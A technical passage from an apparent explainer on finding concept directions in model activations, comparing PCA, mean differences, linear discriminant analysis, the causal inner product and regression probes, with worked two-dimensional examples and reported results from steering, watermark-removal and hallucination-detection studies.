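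The ranking also changes with the model. Xu and colleagues steered two models towards truthful answers on TruthfulQA. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PCA raised multiple-choice accuracy from 50.6% to 62.7%, while the mean difference raised it to only 56.8%. For the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the mean difference was slightly ahead, 60.1% to 59.2%. The mean difference was also slightly better for both models when they wrote their own answers. The results are labelled only "PCA", which doesn't identify which of EasySteer's two versions was used.

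### Removing watermarks from images

The most favourable results for PCA come from image models. Zaigrajew and colleagues study text watermarks that mislead a classifier, such as "husky" on a picture of a cat. They estimate a direction v for the watermark from 500 pairs, each made of the same picture with and without it, and remove that direction from the activation h by computing h − (v·h)v, where v has unit length. They do the same for two image corruptions, shot noise and glass blur. The score is the share of the lost accuracy still missing after the removal, so 0 means full recovery, 1 means no recovery, and anything above 1 means the removal lowered accuracy further.

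| Direction | "Husky" on cat | "Church" on goldfish | Shot noise | Glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA of paired differences | 0.04 | 0.15 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| PCA of pooled activations | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Mean difference | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Difference of medians | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Logistic regression | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

These figures are for SigLIP, one of the three image models in the benchmark. PCA of paired differences scores best on the first watermark and ties with the difference of medians on the second, but it only narrowly beats the mean difference. It made accuracy worse on the two corruptions. Zaigrajew and colleagues rank PCA of pooled activations best on corruptions, but its scores of 0.93 and 0.91 mean it recovered less than a tenth of the lost accuracy, about as little as the mean difference did.

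The first principal component removed the watermarks well but detected them poorly. Its F1 score, which combines how many watermarks a detector finds with how often its detections are correct, was 0.51 for "husky", compared with 0.88 for the mean difference. Centring may explain this. The benchmark always subtracts the clean picture from the watermarked one, so if its PCA routine centres the differences, the component describes how the watermark's effect varies between pictures rather than its average effect. The removal test also suits PCA because the sign of v doesn't affect the result, and neither does its original length once v is scaled to length 1. Adding a vector to a language model requires the right sign and length.

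This success depends on exact pairs. The benchmark has no matched versions of its face photographs with and without a feature such as a smile, so Zaigrajew and colleagues randomly paired pictures that had the feature with pictures that didn't. With DINOv2, another of the image models, PCA of paired differences had an average AUROC of 0.56 over the facial features, compared with 0.83 for the mean difference.

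### When labels are missing

PCA has a clear advantage when nobody knows which member of a pair is the positive one. Suppose each question comes with one true and one false answer, with no record of which is which. Subtracting them in an arbitrary order gives differences that average to about zero, so the mean difference is useless. The second moment does not depend on the order, so with matched pairs, as in the example, PCA still recovers the concept axis exactly. A few labelled examples are then enough to choose its sign.

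Zou and colleagues use random pairs for concepts. If the classes are equally common, half of these pairs have matching labels and contribute only nuisance variation and noise. The second moment of the differences becomes 2Σ + ½ΔμΔμᵀ, where Σ is the within-class covariance, so the concept term is half as large as with labelled pairs. In the example, this moves the top component from 47 to 50 degrees. The matrix is also exactly twice the covariance of the pooled activations, so given enough data, random pairing without normalisation finds the same axis as PCA on the unpaired activations.

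This can work only if the concept is the largest source of variation in the activations, and the template in step 1 is meant to make it so. When Zou and colleagues left the template out, accuracy on pairs of pleasant and unpleasant scenarios fell sharply. With the template, the first component of the raw activations explained far more of the variance than any of the next nine.

"Representation Engineering" builds a truthfulness direction from 50 science questions and answers without using the labels, then uses 25 labelled examples to choose the sign and the layer. On TruthfulQA, picking the answer that scored highest along this direction was right 57% of the time on average over three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat, compared with 32% for picking the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. A fairer comparison is to ask the model how truthful each answer is, which averaged 47% and slightly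 beat the direction on the 13-billion-parameter model.

When labels are available, the mean difference is the safer choice. Zou and colleagues compared several directions for the pleasantness of a scenario, testing how well each worked for detection and steering, and how much accuracy fell when they removed it. PCA did well on all three tests without labels, but the labelled mean difference did best overall. PCA can still help check the pairs. If the top component of the uncentred differences has an absolute cosine close to 1 with the mean difference, the concept probably dominates the pairs. A low cosine means that the pairs vary more in something else, and reading the pairs that score highest and lowest on the component may reveal what it is. If it is another aspect of the same concept, one direction may not be enough to represent the concept.

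## Linear discriminant analysis and covariance whitening

The mean difference doesn't account for how activations spread within each class, and the first principal component can capture that spread instead of the concept. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, uses the spread to correct the mean difference. In the two-dimensional example, this correction produces a much better detector but a worse steering vector.

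### Deriving the discriminant direction

A probe w separates the average scores of the two classes by w·Δμ. As Sadeghi and Becker point out, the mean difference gives the widest gap of any probe of length 1. But a wide gap is of little use if the scores within each class vary even more. Fisher's criterion therefore divides the variance of the score between the classes by its variance within them:

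J(w) = (w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw).

Strictly, the between-class variance is (w·Δμ)² times π(1 − π), where π is the share of positive examples. This factor is the same for every probe, so it doesn't affect which is best. The length of w doesn't matter either, since doubling w multiplies both the ratio's numerator and denominator by 4.

At the maximum, the gradient of J is zero. By the quotient rule, this requires

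(wᵀΣw)Δμ = (w·Δμ)Σw.

Both brackets are just numbers, so Σw must point along Δμ. If Σ has an inverse, this means that, up to scale,

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ.

This is the discriminant direction, for which J = D² = ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ. D is the Mahalanobis distance between the class means, which measures how far apart they are relative to the spread around them.

In the example, the formula gives

Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1.352, −0.864) = (2, 0) − 1.08 × (0.6, 0.8),

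which is the mean difference minus a multiple of the nuisance direction. At unit length it is about (0.84, −0.54), 33 degrees from the concept axis. D² is 2.704, so

AUROC = Φ( √(D²/2) ) = Φ(1.163) ≈ 0.88,

compared with 0.75 for the mean difference. With the halfway threshold, accuracy rises from 69% to 79%.

The improvement comes from the negative weight on the vertical coordinate. This coordinate rises with the nuisance feature, so the negative weight subtracts most of the nuisance from the score. One unit of nuisance raises the score of the mean difference (at unit length) by 0.6 and that of the discriminant by only 0.07. Removing the last 0.07 would weaken the concept signal more than the reduction in variance would help. The discriminant is also much less sensitive to the size of the nuisance. If the nuisance variance rose from 9 to 900, the discriminant's AUROC would still be 0.87,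 compared with 0.53 for the mean difference.

### The mean difference in whitened space

Another way to get the same probe is to rescale the activations first and then take an ordinary difference of means. Whitening replaces each activation h with Σ^(−1/2)h, where Σ^(−1/2) is the symmetric matrix that gives Σ⁻¹ when multiplied by itself. After whitening, the within-class covariance is the identity, so the two long, slanted clouds of the example become round. Marks and Tegmark show that the discriminant's score is the inner product of the whitened mean difference and the whitened activation:

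(Σ^(−1/2)Δμ)·(Σ^(−1/2)h) = ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹h.

In the example, the gap between the class means has a component of 1.2 along the clouds, where the standard deviation is √10, and a component of 1.6 across them, where the standard deviation is 1. Whitening divides each component by its standard deviation, which gives 0.38 and 1.6. The means are now 1.64 apart instead of 2, but the standard deviation is 1 in every direction. Almost all of the remaining gap lies across the original clouds, where the classes are easiest to tell apart.

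In whitened space, a single vector serves as both the probe and the displacement between the classes, but the two convert back to the original coordinates differently. The displacement is multiplied by Σ^(1/2), which returns the mean difference Δμ. The probe has to give every activation the same score as before, so it is multiplied by Σ^(−1/2) and becomes Σ⁻¹Δμ. This follows the rule described by Yao and colleagues that probes and displacements change in opposite ways when the coordinates change. LDA and the difference of means therefore use the same comparison between classes, but LDA gives a vector for reading activations and the difference of means gives one for moving them.

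### When no other detector can do better

If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no score of any kind has a higher AUROC than the discriminant's. The best possible score is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an activation is under each class. Its logarithm is

½(h − μ₋)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₋) − ½(h − μ₊)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₊).

When we multiply this out, the hᵀΣ⁻¹h terms cancel, leaving ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹h plus a constant. Ranking activations by likelihood ratio is therefore the same as ranking them by the discriminant's score. In the example, even a large neural network trained on unlimited data could not get an AUROC above 0.88.

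If the two Gaussian classes have different covariances, the squared terms no longer cancel, and a curved boundary can do better than any straight one. The discriminant still has the highest AUROC of any linear probe, provided Σ is the unweighted average of the two class covariances. If the classes are not Gaussian, the discriminant still maximises Fisher's ratio but may not have the highest AUROC.

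All of this assumes that we know Σ. For a real model, researchers have to estimate a matrix with several thousand rows and columns, often from fewer examples than dimensions. The method also assumes that new data have the same covariance as the training data. The discriminant subtracts a fixed amount of nuisance for each unit of the vertical coordinate, and this amount is wrong if the relationship between the two coordinates changes.

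### The discriminant as a steering vector

To see what happens when we add the discriminant to an activation, we can write it in terms of the two directions from which we built the example. At unit length,

(0.84, −0.54) = 1.25 × (1, 0) − 0.67 × (0.6, 0.8).

Suppose later layers respond to each component of this push as they would to a natural change in the concept or the nuisance feature. Steering along the discriminant then moves the concept forwards by 1.25 units and the nuisance feature backwards by 0.67. If we lengthen the vector to move the concept by a full class gap, it moves the nuisance feature backwards by 1.08, about a third of its standard deviation. If the nuisance feature is text length, steering towards the concept also makes the text shorter.

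Adding the discriminant vector changes the nuisance feature, even though the vector's score hardly depends on that feature, because the concept and nuisance directions are not at right angles. For its score to be nearly independent of the nuisance feature, a vector must be nearly perpendicular to the nuisance direction, and the discriminant is 86 degrees from it. But a vector that leaves the feature unchanged when added must point along the concept direction, which is only 53 degrees from the nuisance direction, so no single vector in this example can meet both conditions.

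### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they used classifiers to interpret brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn against reading a classifier's weights as a map of where a signal comes from. In their hypothetical example, a surgeon who uses such weights to decide where to cut may remove the wrong tissue and leave behind the tissue that should be removed. For a brain-computer interface, the classifier only has to be accurate.

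Their simplest example has two measurement channels. One records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The two weights are equal in size, although the second channel contains none of the signal.

LDA can even give the larger weight to a channel whose mean is the same in both classes. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two Gaussian classes have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) and share a covariance in which the two channels are negatively correlated. The LDA weights are proportional to (1, 2). In their simulation, the class label has a correlation of 0.83 with the first channel, 0.04 with the second, and 0.92 with the LDA score.

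In Haufe and colleagues' terms, a backward model uses a filter w to compute the signal from the data, s = w·h, and a forward model uses a pattern a to describe how the signal appears in the data, h = as + noise. Each entry of the pattern gives the signal's strength and sign in the corresponding channel. In the heartbeat example, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0).

A filter can be converted into a pattern by measuring how each coordinate of the data changes with the filter's score. The slope of a regression of h on the score w·h is

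a = Σ_h w / (wᵀΣ_h w),

where Σ_h is the total covariance, computed over both classes together. The denominator only sets the scale. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* gives the version for several filters at once, Σ_h W Σ_s⁻¹, where the columns of W are the filters and Σ_s is the covariance of their scores. The study used it to find which areas of the cortex contributed to a speech decoder's decisions.

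Applied to the discriminant, the conversion gives back the mean difference. The total covariance is the within-class covariance plus the part that comes from the distance between the means:

Σ_h = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ.

Multiplying this by w = Σ⁻¹Δμ gives

Σ_h w = Δμ + π(1 − π)Δμ(ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ) = (1 + π(1 − π)D²)Δμ.

The bracket is a positive number, so the discriminant's pattern has the same direction as the mean difference. In the example, with equal class sizes, the top left entry of the total covariance is 5.24, compared with 4.24 in the within-class covariance. Multiplying the total covariance by the discriminant (1.352, −0.864) gives (3.352, 0), which is 1.676 times the mean difference (2, 0).

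The conversion doesn't recover the mean difference from every probe. If we use the mean difference as the filter, its pattern is proportional to (5.24, 4.32), about 40 degrees from the concept axis. This pattern is correct for that score, because the score rises with both the concept and the nuisance feature, but it is a poor estimate of the concept direction. With labelled data, we can avoid the problem by computing the mean difference directly instead of converting a probe.

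### Pattern-based concept vectors

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) applies the distinction to image classifiers. Researchers in that field call a concept direction a concept activation vector (CAV) and usually take it from the weights of a linear classifier such as a support vector machine. Pahde and colleagues call this a filter-CAV and propose a pattern-CAV instead. A ridge-regression filter predicts the label from the activation, while the pattern-CAV comes from predicting each coordinate of the activation from the label. Like the pattern-based vector in SWORDBENCH, the pattern-CAV is the difference of means.

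They tested both kinds of vector on concepts they could add or remove. They put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a set of skin photographs, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. They also generated cartoon birds with interchangeable parts. Comparing each picture with its counterpart without the concept gave a known displacement. The pattern-CAV had a higher average cosine with these displacements than the SVM weights did, in all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16 and on all three data sets. The SVM was better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it.

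The alignment result is almost guaranteed, because the known displacements are paired differences and a difference of means estimates their average. The result confirms that a filter differs from a displacement, but the tests of practical use are more informative.

One of these uses is TCAV, a method for checking whether a classifier relies on a concept. It computes the share of images containing the concept for which a small step along the CAV would raise the score of a given class. A share of 0.5 means the concept has little influence. In a two-dimensional simulation of a classifier that ignored the concept, the pattern-CAV always gave zero sensitivity, while the sensitivity for the SVM vector changed with the angle of the noise. Each class of cartoon birds had one defining part, so the classifiers had to rely on it. The pattern-CAV detected this reliance perfectly in three networks. The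 filter-CAVs detected it perfectly in ResNet18 but only imperfectly in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0.

Pahde and colleagues also used the vectors to train networks not to rely on an artefact, by continuing the training with a penalty for sensitivity along the CAV. They measured the artefact's influence with a method that traces each prediction back to parts of the image. In VGG16, the timestamp's share of the evidence for the predictions fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern-CAV and to 54% with the best filter-CAV. For real sticking plasters in the skin photographs, the share fell from 51% to 31% with the pattern-CAV and to 43% with the best filter-CAV.

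The benefits were less clear in the other networks, and sometimes came with drawbacks. In ResNet18, the pattern-CAV raised accuracy on pictures with timestamps from 54% to 73%, while the best filter-CAV raised it to 60%. But the pattern-CAV also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 84% to 76%, whereas the filter-CAVs lowered it by at most two points. On the brightened X-rays, three of the four filter-CAVs gave higher accuracy than the pattern-CAV in that network, and the fourth matched it. Pahde and colleagues recommend filters for deciding whether a concept is present, as in models that first score an image for a list of concepts and then classify it from those scores.

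### Between the discriminant and the mean difference

A researcher doesn't have to choose between correcting fully for the covariance and ignoring it. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to Σ before inverting it gives a family of directions:

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, scaled to length 1.

This formula divides the component of Δμ along each principal axis of the within-class covariance Σ by e + λ, where e is the variance along that axis. When λ is much larger than every variance, all the components are divided by nearly the same number, so the result has nearly the same direction as the mean difference. As λ shrinks, components along low-variance axes get more relative weight. If Σ is invertible, setting λ = 0 gives the discriminant direction.

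Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, because the scale of activations differs greatly between models. Their LLaMA model has a τ of about 0.01 and their Gemma model has one between 4,000 and 7,000, so the same raw λ could give almost the mean difference in one and barely change the covariance in the other. They note that w_λ is a form of regularised discriminant analysis, which Jerome Friedman described in 1989. This method replaces Σ with a mixture of Σ and a round covariance with the same total variance, and the two have equal weight when λ = τ.

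The table below shows the family for the two-dimensional example, where τ is 5.5. The last column gives the change in the nuisance feature when the vector is scaled to move the concept by one class gap.

| λ | Angle from concept axis | AUROC | Nuisance change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (discriminant) | 33° | 0.88 | −1.08 |
| 0.1τ | 31° | 0.88 | −1.02 |
| τ | 19° | 0.84 | −0.70 |
| 10τ | 4° | 0.77 | −0.17 |
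| 100τ | 0.4° | 0.76 | −0.02 |
| ∞ (mean difference) | 0° | 0.75 | 0 |

When the covariance is known, increasing λ steadily worsens detection but eliminates the unwanted push on the nuisance feature. A positive λ can also improve detection when the covariance is estimated, because it limits the effect of estimation errors. Sadeghi and Becker compare detection and steering across this family, testing 13 values of λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ as well as the mean difference.

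### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues also multiply by an inverse covariance, but they compute it from a different set of vectors and use it to build a steering vector. A language model has an output vector for every word in its vocabulary, and it predicts the next word by taking the inner product of each output vector with the final activation. The output vector for "queen" minus the one for "king" therefore acts as a probe whose inner product with the final activation gives the log-odds of "queen" against "king".

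The causal inner product of two such differences, g and g′, is

gᵀ C⁻¹ g′,

where C is the covariance of the output vectors, with every word in the vocabulary counted once. To make independent concepts orthogonal, Park and colleagues assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing whether it is French says little about whether it is male or female. They count each word once, rather than by how often it appears, because in ordinary text the two concepts may well be correlated.

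Suppose the output difference for gender is (1, 0) and the one for language is (0.6, 0.8), and that the vocabulary varies independently along both, with variance 1. Adding (1, 0) to the final activation raises the gender score by 1, but it also raises the language score by 0.6. Here

C⁻¹(1, 0) = (1, −0.75).

Adding this vector still raises the gender score by 1, but it leaves the language score unchanged (0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0). The inverse covariance has turned a vector for reading gender into one that changes only gender.

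LDA multiplies a displacement between activations by the inverse of their within-class covariance to get a probe, whereas Park and colleagues multiply a probe by the inverse of C, the covariance of output vectors, to get a displacement. The within-class covariance also depends on the concept and the examples, and LDA uses it to reduce the effect of nuisance variation on a detector. C depends only on the model's vocabulary, so it is the same for every concept. Whitening activations for LDA therefore doesn't implement the causal inner product, and there is no reason to expect it to make independent concepts orthogonal.

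Park and colleagues tested their version on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters. They estimated directions for 27 concepts from word pairs, and most of these directions were nearly orthogonal to each other under the causal inner product. For prompts such as "Long live the", adding the gender vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king". At the highest strength, "queen" was the most likely next word and "king" was no longer in the top five.

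The steering result is stronger evidence than the orthogonality. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same orthogonality appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. This is plausible, since unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) still uses near-zero causal inner products as a sign that two concepts are separable.

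The choice of C⁻¹ is also partly a convention. Park and colleagues show that requiring independent concepts to be orthogonal leaves one free number for each dimension of the space. They have no principle for choosing these numbers, so they set them all to 1, which gives the formula above.

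## Linear and logistic regression probes

Linear discriminant analysis computes a probe from the class means and the within-class covariance, while regression finds the weights that best predict the labels. The two often give the same direction. When they differ, it is usually because logistic regression gives some training examples much more influence than others.

Marks and Tegmark trace linear probes to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations while the network stays fixed. Been Kim and colleagues (2018) also used the classifier's weights as the concept activation vectors in their method, TCAV.

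### Objectives, gradients and directions

Let yᵢ be 1 if example i has the concept and 0 if it doesn't. Least squares chooses weights w and an intercept b to minimise the average squared error,

(1/n) Σ (w·hᵢ + b − yᵢ)².

Logistic regression first turns the score into a probability, pᵢ = σ(w·hᵢ + b), and minimises the average of −log pᵢ over positive examples and −log(1 − pᵢ) over negative ones. The gradients with respect to w are

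- least squares: (2/n) Σ (w·hᵢ + b − yᵢ)hᵢ
- logistic regression: (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)hᵢ

In both cases, each activation counts in proportion to the error on it. But least squares penalizes predictions that are too far on the correct side. If it predicts 3 for a positive example labelled 1, the squared error is 4, the same as for a prediction of −1. Under logistic regression, the error on a positive example shrinks towards zero as its score rises.

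To get a concept direction from either method, we drop the intercept and divide w by its length. If the fit used rescaled coordinates, we have to undo the rescaling first. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this by dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate.

The discarded length and intercept can still be useful for choosing a steering strength. Moving an activation by α along the unit direction raises a logistic probe's log-odds by α times the length of w, so we can calculate the α needed to reach any target probability. Gao and colleagues set their steering strength this way and reached the target in all eight of their settings. This result follows from the formula, so it isn't evidence about the text the model then writes.

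### Least squares gives the discriminant direction

At the least-squares minimum, the gradient is zero, which requires

Σ_h w = π(1 − π)Δμ,

where Σ_h is the total covariance and π the share of positives. The right-hand side is the covariance between the activation and the label. The previous section showed that multiplying the discriminant direction by Σ_h gives a multiple of Δμ, so the discriminant direction already solves this equation, up to its length.

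In the two-dimensional example with equal classes, the least-squares weights are (0.20, −0.13), which point 33 degrees below the concept axis, just as the discriminant does. The average prediction is 0.30 for negatives and 0.70 for positives, rather than 0 and 1, because the classes overlap, but this affects only the length of w. Least squares and the discriminant give the same direction even if the classes aren't Gaussian, and the match is exact for a finite sample if both methods use the same sample covariance.

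Ridge regression adds λ‖w‖² to the average squared error and leaves the intercept free. The condition becomes

(Σ_h + λI)w = π(1 − π)Δμ.

Substituting Σ_h = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ and moving the last part to the right gives

(Σ + λI)w = π(1 − π)(1 − w·Δμ)Δμ.

The factor in front of Δμ is a positive number, so w points along (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker use this regularised family with the same λ, so the previous section's table of angles and AUROCs also describes ridge regression. A comparison that lists ridge regression and regularised discriminant analysis as separate methods is therefore comparing two settings of one method. Software that sums the squared errors instead of averaging them needs a penalty n times as large for the same result.

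### Logistic regression as a difference of weighted means

For Gaussian classes with equal covariance, logistic regression also gives the discriminant direction. The log-odds of the concept given an activation h are then ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹h plus a constant. Logistic regression models the log-odds as w·h + b, so with unlimited data it finds w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, including the length. In the example this is (1.35, −0.86), nearly seven times as long as the least-squares vector but in the same direction. (Marks and Tegmark state this result for weights of length 1, but it needs the length to be free, because whitening changes lengths.)

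For other distributions, the two methods can give different directions. Gao and colleagues add a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the logistic loss, again with a free intercept. At the minimum,

λw = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)hᵢ.

The free intercept makes the errors on the positives add up to the same total as the errors on the negatives. So w is a positive multiple of

(weighted mean of the positives) − (weighted mean of the negatives),

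where the weight of each example is the probe's error on it. A penalised logistic probe is therefore always a difference of means, but one that gives more weight to the examples the probe finds hard.

When λ is very large, w shrinks towards zero and every example gets nearly the same probability. The free intercept sets this probability to π. All positives then have the same error, as do all negatives, and the equation becomes

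λw → π(1 − π)Δμ.

As the penalty grows, the logistic regression direction converges to the ordinary mean difference, whatever the distribution of the data. If the coordinates are standardised first, it converges to the mean difference of the standardised coordinates, which generally points in a different direction in the original space.

The free intercept is essential unless the classes are balanced or the activations centred. If the penalty also applies to the intercept, or there isn't one, every probability tends to ½ instead of π, and the limit becomes

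π(1 − π)Δμ + (π − ½)m,

where m is the mean of all the activations. Suppose 80% of the examples are positive and we move every activation in the two-dimensional example up by 10. The mean difference stays at (2, 0), but the formula gives (0.5, 3), which is about 81 degrees away from it.

Between the two extremes, the Gaussian case has a simple answer. Stein's lemma, an identity for averages over Gaussian variables, turns the condition at the minimum into λw = AΔμ − BΣw, where A is a positive number and B is the average of p(1 − p). Rearranging shows that w points along

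(Σ + (λ/B)I)⁻¹Δμ.

Penalised logistic regression therefore gives the same family of directions as ridge regression, but with a penalty of λ/B instead of λ. Since p(1 − p) is never more than ¼, this effective penalty is at least 4λ. It is much larger when most of the predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1, because B is then small.

### When a probe can separate the classes perfectly

A training set is linearly separable if some probe and threshold classify every example correctly. This is easy in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a linear probe can fit any labelling of 100 activations in general position, even a random one. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) notes that separability is very likely whenever there are many more dimensions than examples, and Gao and colleagues report that labelled activations are often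 nearly separable.

Logistic regression without a penalty then has no finite solution. If w and b classify every training example correctly, doubling both makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss. The loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without bound.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that under gradient descent the weights keep growing but their direction converges to the maximum-margin separator, the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. When the weights are large, the error on a correctly classified example is roughly e to the power of minus its score (with the sign reversed for negatives). An example with a score of 10 therefore has about 22,000 times as much influence on the next step as one with a score of 20, and this ratio grows with the weights. Eventually only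 the support vectors, the examples nearest the boundary, affect the direction, which is a weighted mean of the positive support vectors minus a weighted mean of the negative ones.

This makes the maximum-margin direction sensitive to single examples. Suppose 500 negatives all lie at (−1, 0), 499 positives lie at (1, 0) and one positive lies at (0.5, 0.5). The unusual example turns the mean difference by 0.03 degrees, but it turns the maximum-margin direction by 18 degrees because it is now the only positive support vector.

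When there are far more dimensions than examples, many of the training examples can be support vectors. If all of them are, the examples within each class get the same score, so the direction must be perpendicular to all the within-class variation in the training set. The direction is then the part of the mean difference that is perpendicular to that variation. Sadeghi and Becker show that, as λ goes to zero, their regularised family converges to the same direction if the estimated covariance is singular, as it is when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

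In practice, training may stop well short of the maximum-margin limit. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance to this limit typically shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, while the loss falls like 1/t. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. If the classes are balanced and the weights and intercept start at zero, every example initially has an error of ½, and the first step goes exactly along the mean difference. Stopping early thus acts somewhat like a large penalty.

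An explicit penalty also generally keeps the probe's direction from reaching the maximum-margin separator. Soudry and colleagues cite a result by Rosset and colleagues (2004) that the penalised direction approaches this separator as the penalty shrinks to zero, but generally differs from it at any fixed penalty. They add that adaptive optimisers such as Adam can lead to a different separator.

### The interference argument

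Marks and Tegmark use the maximum-margin limit to argue that logistic regression can miss the truth direction even in clean data. As in the two-dimensional example, they assume a nuisance feature at an oblique angle to the truth direction, but here the classes are separable. Logistic regression then tilts the probe to reduce interference from the nuisance feature, while the mean difference still points along the truth direction.

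We can see the tilt by simplifying the two-dimensional example. Put the true statements at (1, 0) and the false ones at (−1, 0), then move each statement by up to 0.3 units either way along the nuisance direction (0.6, 0.8), with no other noise. The false statements nearest the boundary are those with the highest nuisance value, and the nearest true statements are those with the lowest. The maximum-margin direction is the difference between them:

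(2, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.64, −0.48).

The probe is 16 degrees from the truth direction. The nuisance feature has the same average in both classes, but its average differs between the two classes' support vectors, so logistic regression has introduced a confound that was not in the data set. If the statements move by up to 0.6 units, the tilt reaches 37 degrees. The probe is then exactly perpendicular to the nuisance direction, and moving the statements further has no effect.

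The argument holds even when the classes aren't separable. In the original example the classes overlap heavily, and logistic regression converges to the discriminant, which tilts by 33 degrees for the same reason. When the classes overlap, the tilt depends on the whole within-class covariance instead of a few extreme examples. The argument also applies before training reaches its limit, although a large penalty or early stopping can remove most of the tilt.

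Marks and Tegmark centre the data first, so the probes in their argument have no intercept. With balanced, symmetric classes the best intercept is zero anyway, so omitting it changes nothing. But if 90% of the statements in the simplified example were true, the overall mean would be at (0.8, 0), and the boundary of a probe without an intercept would have to pass through that point, very close to the true statements. The tilt would then rise from 16 to 37 degrees, even though the nuisance feature varied no more than before. Soudry and colleagues warn that treating the intercept as the weight of an extra coordinate that always equals 1 gives a different separator from the standard one, because the margin calculation then penalises the intercept too.

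Whether real features are far enough from orthogonal is harder to judge. Marks and Tegmark point to superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, in which case some features must overlap. These overlaps could be tiny, but together they can tilt a probe a lot, even if no single nuisance feature resembles the concept. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Correcting for one feature with that overlap tilts a probe by only about 1 degree, but correcting fully for 1,000 such features, all mutually orthogonal, would tilt it by about 41 degrees, given enough data to estimate them all.

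### How far apart the directions are in practice

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, measured the difference directly. They had each model answer the same user prompts under two opposing system prompts, such as one that told it to report its mistakes truthfully and one that told it to deflect. They averaged the activations over each response, then compared the logistic-regression direction with the mean difference at every layer. The average cosines were:

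| | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| **Compassion** | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| **Honesty** | 0.94 | 0.80 |

A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of 8 degrees, and a cosine of 0.80 to 37 degrees, which is slightly more than the tilt of the discriminant in the two-dimensional example. At a cosine of 0.80, a probe of length 1 has a component of length 0.6 perpendicular to the mean difference.

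Herbster and colleagues attribute the low value to weaker separation between honest and dishonest responses in Qwen. They argue that when the classes overlap more, the decision boundary rotates to classify more examples correctly. This can't be quite right for the training data, because the honesty set has only 50 scenarios with two responses each. In a space this large, a linear probe can almost certainly classify 100 activations perfectly, however they are labeled.

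The weighted-means formula suggests a better version of the same explanation. If the gap between the classes is large compared with the spread within them, a penalised probe has about the same error on every example in a class, so its direction stays close to the mean difference. If the gap is small, the errors vary more, and the hard examples move the direction away from the mean difference.

The penalty may also account for some of the 37 degrees. Herbster and colleagues used C = 1.0 throughout, which in the usual convention means λ = 1/n, or 0.01 for the honesty data. The strength of this penalty depends on the scale of the activations. In Sadeghi and Becker's smaller Llama model, where the average within-class variance τ is about 0.01, this λ would act like a penalty of at least 4τ for Gaussian classes and keep the probe fairly close to the mean difference. The activations in their Qwen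 model were about four times as long, which would make the same setting weaker. Scale can't explain everything, since the cosine for compassion in Qwen was 0.98, but refitting the honesty probe with several penalties would show how much the angle depends on the penalty.

Herbster and colleagues suggest that logistic regression may be preferable when the classes are hard to separate. That is reasonable for detection, but the interference argument is a reason for caution when steering, because the probe also tilts most in these cases. They use logistic regression mainly because its intercept provides a threshold, and two of their steering methods change only the tokens that score below it.

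The agreement in their table does not hold for all data. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments on truthfulness and sentiment, the directions at the probe end of the family had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference (angles of roughly 63 to 76 degrees). They computed these directions from the closed formula rather than by training a logistic probe. They also used single-token activations from varied answers and reviews, which probably contain more nuisance variation than averages over whole responses to matched prompts.

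Some evidence also suggests that the covariance correction accounts for most of what a trained probe adds. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) studied how to detect hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up, in three models with about 7 billion parameters each. Discriminant analysis with a regularised covariance closed about 73% of the gap between one-dimensional and full-dimensional classifiers. Logistic regression with a ridge penalty reached an AUROC of 0.952, and none of twelve more complicated classifiers clearly beat it.

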